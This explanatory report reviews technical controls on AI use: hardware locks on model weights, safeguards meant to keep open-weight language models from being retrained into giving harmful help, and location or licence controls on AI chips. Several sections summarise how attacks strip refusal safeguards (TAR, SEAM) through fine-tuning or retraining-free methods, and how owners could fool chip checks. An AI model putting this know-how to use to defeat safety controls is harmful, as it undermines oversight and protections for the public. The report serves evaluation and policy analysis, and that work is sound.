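| BERT, recognising paraphrases | 5% of the weights set to zero | 84% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, from 32-bit numbers | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 92% | 25% |
| ResNet-50, from 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 50% | 43% |

The last lock failed because the two number formats were too similar. It reduced the authorised user's accuracy by 39 percentage points and barely affected anyone else's.

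An unauthorised user can also imitate the approved configuration in software. Doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. A customer who wanted to avoid a large licence fee might accept the slowdown.

When the unapproved configuration had half its weights set to zero, an attacker with the training data could retrain the model and recover most of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 in about five epochs. With 5% or 25% of the weights set to zero, retraining did not restore the accuracy of an unlocked model. Another attack, which took fewer resources and no retraining, recovered much of the accuracy in some configurations and hardly any in others.

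Clifford and colleagues liken the cost of removing a soft lock to that of fine-tuning the model for its task, while a 2025 poster for *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* likens it to that of initial training. For a large language model, initial training can cost millions of euros, and fine-tuning far less. The experiments better support the lower figure. Creating the locks took about one GPU-hour per trial on average, and locking the image models took 25 epochs, five times as many as the successful attack.

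A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key computed from the device. With the right key, a small image model classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and with a wrong key 10%. Since this is essentially encryption, its strength depends on how hard the key is to guess. Clifford and colleagues tried or proposed three sources for it:

- **Timing:** the number of clock cycles a GPU needs for a series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits. By the team's measurements, trying every possible key on the small model would take between 4 and 33 days of processor time, depending on the scrambling method. Two Nvidia cards built on the same chip also gave the same key.
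- **Rounding errors:** small numerical differences between chips. These also change with the version of the software, so an update could lock out an honest customer.
- **Memory at start-up:** the random state of a chip's memory when it is switched on. This gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but according to the poster it needs firmware support that is missing.

Clifford and colleagues do not consider attackers with physical access to approved hardware, and state that none of these locks provides security on its own. The hospital has an approved server, so it could read the unscrambled weights from ordinary memory and pass them on without the hard lock. A soft lock would stay in the copied weights, but the hospital could also tell the recipient which configuration works. These locks are more useful against someone who has only the file, such as a competitor who buys a leaked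 copy.

### Locks that withhold a few weights

CoreLocker, a 2024 system by Wang and colleagues, needs no special hardware properties. Before handing over the model, the developer sets a small share of its most influential weights to zero. An authorised user restores them with a key that lists their positions and original values. Removing 5% of the weights reduced every tested image model to random guessing, and the method required no retraining.

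An ordinary update broke the lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) locked a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, then retrained the locked model on other tasks. The remaining weights learned the new task, so the model worked well without the key. The paper's new system, AdaLoc, confines every update to the 5% of weights that form the key. The table compares the two systems after retraining. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes.

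| New task | CoreLocker with key / without | AdaLoc with key / without | AdaLoc without key, after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1% / 81.7% | 92.6% / 10.0% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% / 80.1% | 91.3% / 10.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% / 76.3% | 88.9% / 1.0% | 6.1% |

The attacker in the last column retrained the locked model with up to 20% as much data as the original training set. Wang and colleagues tested only retraining and relied on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker for other methods of attack. The developer and its customers must follow AdaLoc's rule about updates, but an attacker can retrain any weight. CoreLocker's results after an update suggest how well an attacker with a complete training set might do. Both papers assume that the attacker has little data, and CoreLocker's explains that someone with plenty could train a competing model anyway.

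Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that if the developer removes the largest weights, a share α of the total, from each of L layers, an upper limit on how much the model's outputs vary shrinks to at most about (1 − α)^L of its former value. With α = 0.05 and 152 layers, that is 0.04%. A model whose outputs hardly vary is useless because it responds to every input in nearly the same way. The proof assumes a simplified network and doesn't address how hard the locked model is to repair. To support their claim that nobody can feasibly reconstruct the missing weights, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. But an attacker doesn't need those exact weights, only others that work about as well.

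The papers rely on trusted hardware, such as a TEE, to store the key, and *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* excludes attacks on that hardware. The hospital's server would contain both the locked model and the key, so the lock adds little if the hospital can break the TEE. Because the key consists of the model's missing weights, publishing it would let anyone unlock every copy of that model, which is a class break.

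### A lock that opens for a pattern

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained image models to answer correctly only when a picture contains a small pattern, which the design derives from the approved device's hardware. During training, pictures had correct labels if they contained the pattern and wrong labels otherwise. A ResNet-18 then classified 94.13% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with the pattern and 6.02% without it. The lock was weaker on CIFAR-100, where accuracy without the pattern was 13.74%, well above the 1% expected from guessing.

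The team also tested retraining on 100 images for ten epochs, and the accuracy hardly changed. That is a very small attack, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock by searching for a substitute pattern. The attack restored the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.26%, slightly more than the genuine pattern gave. When they added random noise to the training images, the same attack reached only 14.18%, but the authorised user's accuracy fell to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the model trained with noise gave an authorised user only 18.52% accuracy, compared with 56.27% for an unprotected model.

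### Two meanings of "certifiable"

Yang and colleagues call their hardened lock certifiable, a term that has a technical meaning in machine learning. They use a method called randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, the vote stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

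R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.8, for example, R is about 0.76.

This guarantee covers changes to the picture, not changes to the weights such as retraining. It also depends on the majority vote, which an attacker who has the weights can skip. Even with the vote, the genuine pattern must be a change of at least size R, because it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The guarantee cannot rule out a substitute of the same size. The evidence that the hardened lock resists substitutes comes mainly from the team's test with one attack.

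A certificate from an institution is a different kind of statement:

| | Mathematical guarantee | Institutional certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A proof from stated assumptions | A laboratory's tests and a certification body's review |
| Attacks covered | All attacks of one defined kind, including unknown ones | Those the evaluators considered, within the security target |
| Effect of a new attack | The proof stands, but the attack may fall outside it | The certification body may withdraw the certificate |
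| Responsibility | Anyone can check the proof | The manufacturer, the laboratory and the certification body have continuing duties |

An evaluator could use such a proof as evidence, but would still have to check whether its assumptions hold for the device owner. The assumption that only the picture changes is false for someone who holds the weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

The developer of an open-weight model can't use a lock, because everyone is supposed to be able to run the model. Training it to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and a modest amount of retraining can remove the refusals.

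Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from 2024, prepares the model for this. At each round of training, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights θ so that the attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the developer minimises

E[L_harm(attack(θ))] + λ · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, the first term measures harm after an attack, and the second measures how far the model has lost its ordinary abilities. A later method, SEAM, tries to make harmful retraining damage the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a poor model.

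Developers of such safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best safeguards withstood only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers.

Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost those abilities.

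For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. The version of TAR that its developers published had a worst score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But it scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve the score on the other two.

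Some safeguards withstood a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After the team had tuned it, a method called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the tuned safeguards had a harm score of at least 0.82. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights and no added safeguards, showed no sign that size offers protection.

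### An attack with no retraining

A safeguard against retraining may not stop someone who attacks the model without retraining it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such safeguards, TAR and SEAM, against two known methods that need few resources and no retraining. They report that the success rate of harmful requests rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the test.

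TAR resisted attacks better than SEAM. On a model with 8 billion weights, the stronger of the two attack methods succeeded in 26% to 62% of cases against TAR and 73% to 96% against SEAM. A request counted as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, so these rates overstate what a single attempt would achieve. But ten variants chosen in advance reached 85% of the full rate on average. Kuo and colleagues proposed an addition to existing safeguards that lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%.

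If a developer had advertised either safeguard as resistant to 1,000 steps of retraining, the claim could have been correct but still given the public little information about the risk, because these attackers did not need to retrain the model.

### Filtering the training data

Kuo and colleagues attribute the weakness to dangerous knowledge that the model retains even when it refuses to share it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. They reported that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and that filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities.

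That is far more than the several hundred steps that other safeguards withstood, though the figures come from the method's developers. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards based on refusal, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those figures. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool, a limit that refusals do not have. Filtering also suits only knowledge that a developer can separate from what the model needs for legitimate work.

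### What a certifier could state

A certifier could make a precise statement about either kind of control. For a lock, the certifier might state that accuracy stayed below 30% against an attacker who had 20% of the training data and 50 GPU-hours but no key or approved device. For a safeguard, the certifier might state that the harm score stayed below 0.2 after every listed attack that used up to 1,000 steps, 10 million tokens and 50 GPU-hours and preserved 90% of the model's general performance.

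A laboratory could test both statements and repeat the tests. The first, however, assumes "no approved device", much as other certificates assume a locked server room. That assumption becomes false when the hospital accepts delivery. The second describes the open-weight user more realistically, but it covers only the listed attacks.

A budget of this kind resembles attack potential, since both express resistance as the effort an attack takes. ENISA's smart-card factors fit model weights poorly, however:

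| Factor | Counterpart for model weights | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the attack, plus hours of computation | Using more chips shortens the computation |
| Expertise | Skill in choosing an attack and its settings | Software can automate much of the search |
| Knowledge of the product | The model's structure and the safeguard's method | Often public, so it earns no points |
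| Samples | Copies of the file | Copies are free, and a failed attack destroys nothing |
| Equipment | Chips for retraining | Attackers can rent them by the hour |
| No equivalent | Training data | Scarce for some subjects and plentiful for others |

Suppose an expert needs just under a month and equipment worth less than €10,000 to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model. On the smart-card table, finding the attack scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, a total of 9. The expert can then publish the altered weights, and later users don't have to repeat the work. By the reasoning of ENISA's master-key rule, exploitation therefore adds no points, and a total of 9 is too low for the safeguard to get a rating.

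Even a much better safeguard could not be rated above Basic, because a product with a public design and free copies can score at most 20 points for identification. This limit results from how the product is distributed, although ENISA did not design the table for this purpose.

### Why a retraining budget is hard to fix

Training steps have no standard size. A thousand steps use about 4 million tokens if each step has 8 examples of 512 tokens, but about 131 million if each has 64 examples of 2,048 tokens. A certificate would therefore need to state limits on tokens and computation as well as steps.

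Retraining a model on even a large number of tokens can take little computing time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Retraining a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A data-centre chip that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish in under nine hours. Most of the attacker's effort would go into finding suitable data and discovering what works, which a budget of training steps does not measure.

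The cost of an attack also falls as chips improve. If the price of computation halved every two years, an attack that cost €10,000 when the certificate was issued would cost €2,500 four years later. A certification body can withdraw an outdated certificate, but people who have already downloaded the weights will still have them.

The largest difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of attacks. Chip evaluators have the same problem, but they have decades of experience with a fairly stable set of techniques. TAR's simulated attacks did not make it resistant to the methods that Kuo and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues found that existing attacks largely failed against their lock, but one designed for it succeeded completely. A certifier would at least have to test attacks that don't retrain the model and pay independent researchers to design attacks for the specific product.

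### The case for cost and delay

Defenders of these controls reply that they never claimed the protection was perfect. Clifford and colleagues recommend soft locks mainly to deter casual misuse, and present all their locks as additions to encryption and trusted hardware. A lock that halves a stolen model's speed makes the model less attractive to a competitor who pays for computation by the hour.

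Safeguards may also help users who mean no harm, because retraining a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one safeguard reduced the average harm score after such retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, but did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. A certifier could test this benefit more reliably than resistance to attacks, because an honest user does not look for the safeguard's weakest point.

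Like obfuscated code, a safeguard delays deliberate misuse only until the first successful attacker shares the result, which could take years for an obscure model and days for a popular one. The delay is useful if other defences improve in the meantime, but a developer who relies on it needs to estimate how long it will last, and a count of retraining steps does not provide that estimate.

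## Usage controls built into AI chips

Several proposals put the usage control in the data-centre chip itself, because an owner can copy and alter a model file on any computer, but nobody can copy a chip. An operator has to buy, install and power each chip, and a control built into it stays there. The restricting party is usually the US government, which limits exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The device owner is the company that runs the data centre.

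Location checks show the restricting party where a chip is, or where it cannot be, but leave it running. Other controls stop the chip from computing or limit what it can compute. A smuggled chip therefore works indefinitely if the smuggler evades a location check, but one that needs a licence stops working when the licence runs out.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only until it has used up an allowance signed by a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out a minimal version that existing chips might receive as an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. It works in five steps:

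1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence. The chip itself needs no network connection.
2. The regulator signs a small file that names the chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the licence number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
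5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under seven days.

An owner who could erase the record of used licences could use one licence forever. Petrie suggests keeping the record in tiny fuses on the chip, which cannot be reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, weekly licences would run out in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Honest owners can lose more with longer licences, because the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power.

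The firmware version needs three hardware features: a signature check on the firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip describes the first two, and Petrie infers the third from them. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and dedicated hardware two to four years. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the H100's protection against old firmware "likely not sufficiently secure", so the scheme could need new chips.

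To get around the licence, an owner would have to do one of the following:

- run firmware that lacks the check
- reset the record of used licences
- interfere with the meter or the halting mechanism
- obtain the signing key of the regulator or the chip maker.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version. He expects them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but he bases this on judgement rather than measurement. He gives tamper protection only medium importance. That rating suits a design meant for quick release, but an evaluator who treated the owner as the attacker would probably rate tamper protection higher.

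A firmware flaw is more dangerous because an owner could exploit it on every chip without opening any of them. Petrie points out that a single flawed release signed by the manufacturer would remain usable indefinitely on any chip whose owner had not installed a later version.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers had trouble finding them. That February, Nvidia announced a usage control for its new GeForce RTX 3060 card in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Nvidia said the card would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and run them at about half speed. It offered miners a separate line of products.

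In March 2021, Nvidia itself released a test version of its driver (the software that operates the card) that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but owners had already downloaded it. In May 2021, Nvidia extended a revised limiter to other models. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

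The limiter delayed many miners for about a year, which may have helped Nvidia during a shortage. But both failures were class breaks that owners could download and use without a laboratory. According to Petrie, offline licensing is probably simpler to build because the chip does not have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. It would still depend on the manufacturer never signing a release that omits the check.

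### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version that uses the attestation key already built into advanced AI chips. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers with a message that only its key could have produced, and the landmark measures the time from sending the challenge to receiving the answer.

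No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. Because the measured time t includes both directions, the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most

d ≤ 300,000 km/s × t / 2.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has bought the chip and the landmark is in Singapore. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km away. The Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan are both more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in either.

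If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, within a circle that includes both Malaysia and southern China. A fast answer can rule out more distant places, but a slow one doesn't show whether the chip has moved, because the network may have been slow.

The landmark therefore has to be close to the chip. To rule out a country 300 km away, the whole exchange must take less than 2 milliseconds. Every millisecond the chip takes to prepare its answer adds 150 km to the radius within which it could be located.

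*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of the same calculation with several measurement points. The test accepted the true site and rejected 9 of 11 decoy sites around the world. One of the 169 responding measurement points gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. The method discarded that point, but the error shows that someone also has to verify where the measurement points are.

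Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are easier to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

Estimates of the cost of location verification are low for an industry of this size. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The $12.5 million figure corresponds to 500 servers at $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

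Estimates of how soon the method could be ready vary more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list it among the methods that could be ready in about a year. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" gives two to four years.

### How an owner could evade a location check

Some location checks measure how quickly a chip returns a signed reply to a landmark, a server at a known location. An owner who extracts the chip's key can defeat this check by having an ordinary computer in Malaysia send correctly signed replies on time while the chip works in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes replacing the key with a fingerprint of the chip's physical characteristics, which would be harder for an attacker to copy. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale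 tests.

An owner without the key can still affect the timing. Avellar and Grunewald note that a roundabout route makes a chip look farther away, while fast private cables can make it look closer than it is. The cables mislead a verifier only if it assumes ordinary network speeds. For example, if it assumes that signals in the region average 100,000 km per second, it will read a 20-millisecond round trip as a distance of 1,000 km. Light in a direct optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so the chip could be 2,000 km away. A verifier that uses the speed of light in a vacuum cannot make this mistake, but it needs more landmarks to get useful results.

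An owner could also take control of a landmark or prevent the chip from responding. A chip that does not respond can still compute, so the restricting party has to investigate. The cause may be innocent, because a chip cannot respond while it is in transit or in a warehouse. According to Transformer, chips usually disappear at this stage, when a shell company in a third country relabels them and ships them on. The check can then show only that a chip never began responding when it should have.

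The next step would be a visit, though owners can deceive inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with the serial numbers of servers already shipped to China, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. It would be harder to fool inspectors with a replica if they also checked that the machine was running and requested a signed response from its chip.

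Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could instead pick a chip by serial number and order the owner to send it to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners would lose little, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, about 0.45% a year needed replacing.

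### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a much stronger device, the flexHEG. It has two parts:

- **The guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out, sign statements about them and, if its firmware says so, block work that breaks a rule.
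- **The enclosure** surrounds both processors and all of the AI chip's memory. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

A flexHEG would work as follows:

1. Whoever has authority over the device sets its rules. This could be the owner alone or a group of states.
2. The guarantee processor checks each job against the rules. A rule might require a valid licence, nearby landmarks or a limit on the total computation used to train a model.
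3. It signs a statement that reveals only what the other side needs to know, for instance that training stayed below a limit.
4. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the device has to install an update. If it does not, the guarantee processor stops the AI chip.

A flexHEG can locate a chip and disable it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses the less drastic option of limiting how many accelerators an owner can connect, which would prevent the largest training runs but allow smaller jobs.

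The design also addresses the problem with the hospital's server. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only one specific flexHEG device could decrypt them. The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments relied on access to the connection between the processor and its memory, but in a flexHEG that connection is inside the enclosure.

To defeat the controls, an owner would have to get through the enclosure without setting off the sensors, find a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware, or corrupt the supply chain or the people who sign updates. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to resist even attacks by states, and the design to be fully open source so that rival states can inspect it. ENISA's scoring gives a design points if attackers need secret knowledge of it, so a fully open design would not earn those points.

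Nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure is practical for AI chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They say only that the key components could be ready "in the coming years". Petrie earlier estimated that a hardware version of offline licensing, a simpler device, would take two to four years.

The path to adoption for usage controls built into AI chips relied partly on the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from January 2025 that required strict security at some foreign data centres running controlled models. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies still want to keep models and data secret, but this demand comes mostly from owners who want protection from others and may not pay for a device that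 restricts them.

| | Offline licensing in firmware | Location check by delay | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Disables the chip when the allowance ends | Locates the chip | Can do both |
| Hardware needed | Firmware checks, protection against old firmware, permanent memory | A secret key in each chip, and a network of landmarks | A guarantee processor and a tamper-responding enclosure |
| Estimated time to build | 3 to 6 months, or 2 to 4 years with dedicated hardware | 6 months to 4 years | Several years; no firm estimate |
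| What the owner must defeat | The firmware, the licence record, the meter or a signing key | The chip's key, the timing or a landmark | The enclosure, the processor's firmware or the update signers |

### Certificates and outside reviews

All three designs depend on how well the chip resists attacks by its owner, so a certificate would be useful evidence. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale has a certificate that covers physical attacks by the owner. Petrie described public documentation of AI chips' security features as "quite limited". His case for the H100 relies on Nvidia's own product brief rather than a laboratory's findings.

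One relevant kind of outside assessment is a FIPS 140-3 listing. A regulator would need to check the listing's security level and whether it covers the licence meter and the circuit that halts the chip, or only the block that stores the keys.

The other is a review under OCP S.A.F.E., a programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Approved outside firms examine a device's security, particularly its firmware. They could find the kind of mistake that disabled the mining limiter in March 2021, if they examined the release that contained it. A review of firmware code does not measure how long the chip would withstand physical probing by its owner.

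rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a certificate designed for this purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, would certify chips with other agencies, and export rules would become stricter only for less secure chips. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to add controls. Petrie recommends that researchers with no ties to chip makers attack any licensing design before its release, because manufacturers may care more about low cost and convenience for customers.

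### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act in December 2026

Of the three designs, only the location check is in commercial use. Nvidia presented its version, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring a company's GPUs. According to TRT World, it uses the chip's confidential-computing functions to estimate the chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional service cannot track owners who don't install it.

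On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the providers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

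The requirement closes part of the gap that PC Guide identified, but it does not apply to every foreign owner. It also relies on Nvidia's commercial leverage, which gives a reason to comply to cloud providers that want more chips, but not to shell companies that plan to disappear after one shipment.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Members of both US parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. As introduced, it covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Requiring reports of tampering would give the government a chance to learn when an owner has broken a chip's controls.

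The bill leaves the choice of technology open. It requires location verification with "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). An amended version from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and landmark pings. If the final law is equally broad, a manufacturer could comply without changing the chip.

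By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. In this form, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

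The Act would not disable a diverted chip, which would keep working for whoever had it. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, the bill cannot be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a set area. If a chip went missing, the government could prosecute the exporter or refuse further licences.

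Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. The licence check would be a disabling control, so its success would depend much more on whether owners could remove it.

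The best recent comparison of location methods is a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They found that landmark pings and physical inspections were the two best methods and that pings were more cost-effective. The summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends pings supplemented by a small number of inspections. In the EU, tachograph data similarly helps officers decide which lorries to stop.

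### Objections and replies

#### Backdoors and foreign trust

Critics argue that a control that reports to or obeys a government is a backdoor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read protected communications. Only one commercial phone used it. In 2025, China's main cybersecurity regulator also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

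Supporters reply that a location check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data. The chip only proves its identity and responds quickly to the landmark, and the response time indicates roughly how far away the chip is. This is a good answer to the comparison with Clipper, because Clipper was meant to expose private messages. Some risks remain, because new firmware can contain new flaws and a list of thousands of chips' locations would be valuable to an attacker.

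The reply does not work for offline licensing or a flexHEG with compulsory updates. A regulator can shut down a foreign data centre by ceasing to issue licences, and it is meant to have that power. Petrie and colleagues try to make this acceptable by allowing several states to share control of the rules and by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But whoever controls the updates could still stop the chip by withholding them, so a foreign buyer would have reason to worry even if the design had no hidden functions.

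Distrust could also reduce sales. Transformer reports the argument that customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, leaving the United States with less influence over AI hardware. In September 2025, Transformer wrote that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. The risk would grow as alternatives improved, particularly if American chips could be disabled as well as located.

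#### "Untested" technology

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Researchers had already demonstrated a basic version of the tracking on H100 chips, and because Nvidia decided in November to require Fleet Intelligence, it is difficult to argue that tracking is impossible.

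The word "untested" is still partly fair. Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs show that the software can run on many machines, but most or all of these belong to customers who agreed to install it, so they don't show what happens when an owner tries to deceive it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that checks in firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a strong point unless a class break lets one program fake the location of all of them.

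#### Cost and the scale of smuggling

The Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The estimated costs of landmarks and firmware are small beside Nvidia's revenue, but the estimates come largely from researchers who favour the idea, and they leave out inspections and investigations of chips that do not respond. As introduced, the bill gave the industry only 180 days after enactment to comply. That might be enough for a firmware update, but major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

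Whether usage controls are worthwhile depends on how much smuggling there is. In October 2026, Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. These claims could both be true, because $1 billion worth of chips may be a small share of China's total capacity and still be enough for a serious AI project.

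#### Where a chip is and who uses it

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore without moving any chips. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU's location is therefore weak evidence of who is using it. A landmark server used to check the chip's location would correctly place it in Singapore, whoever was renting it.

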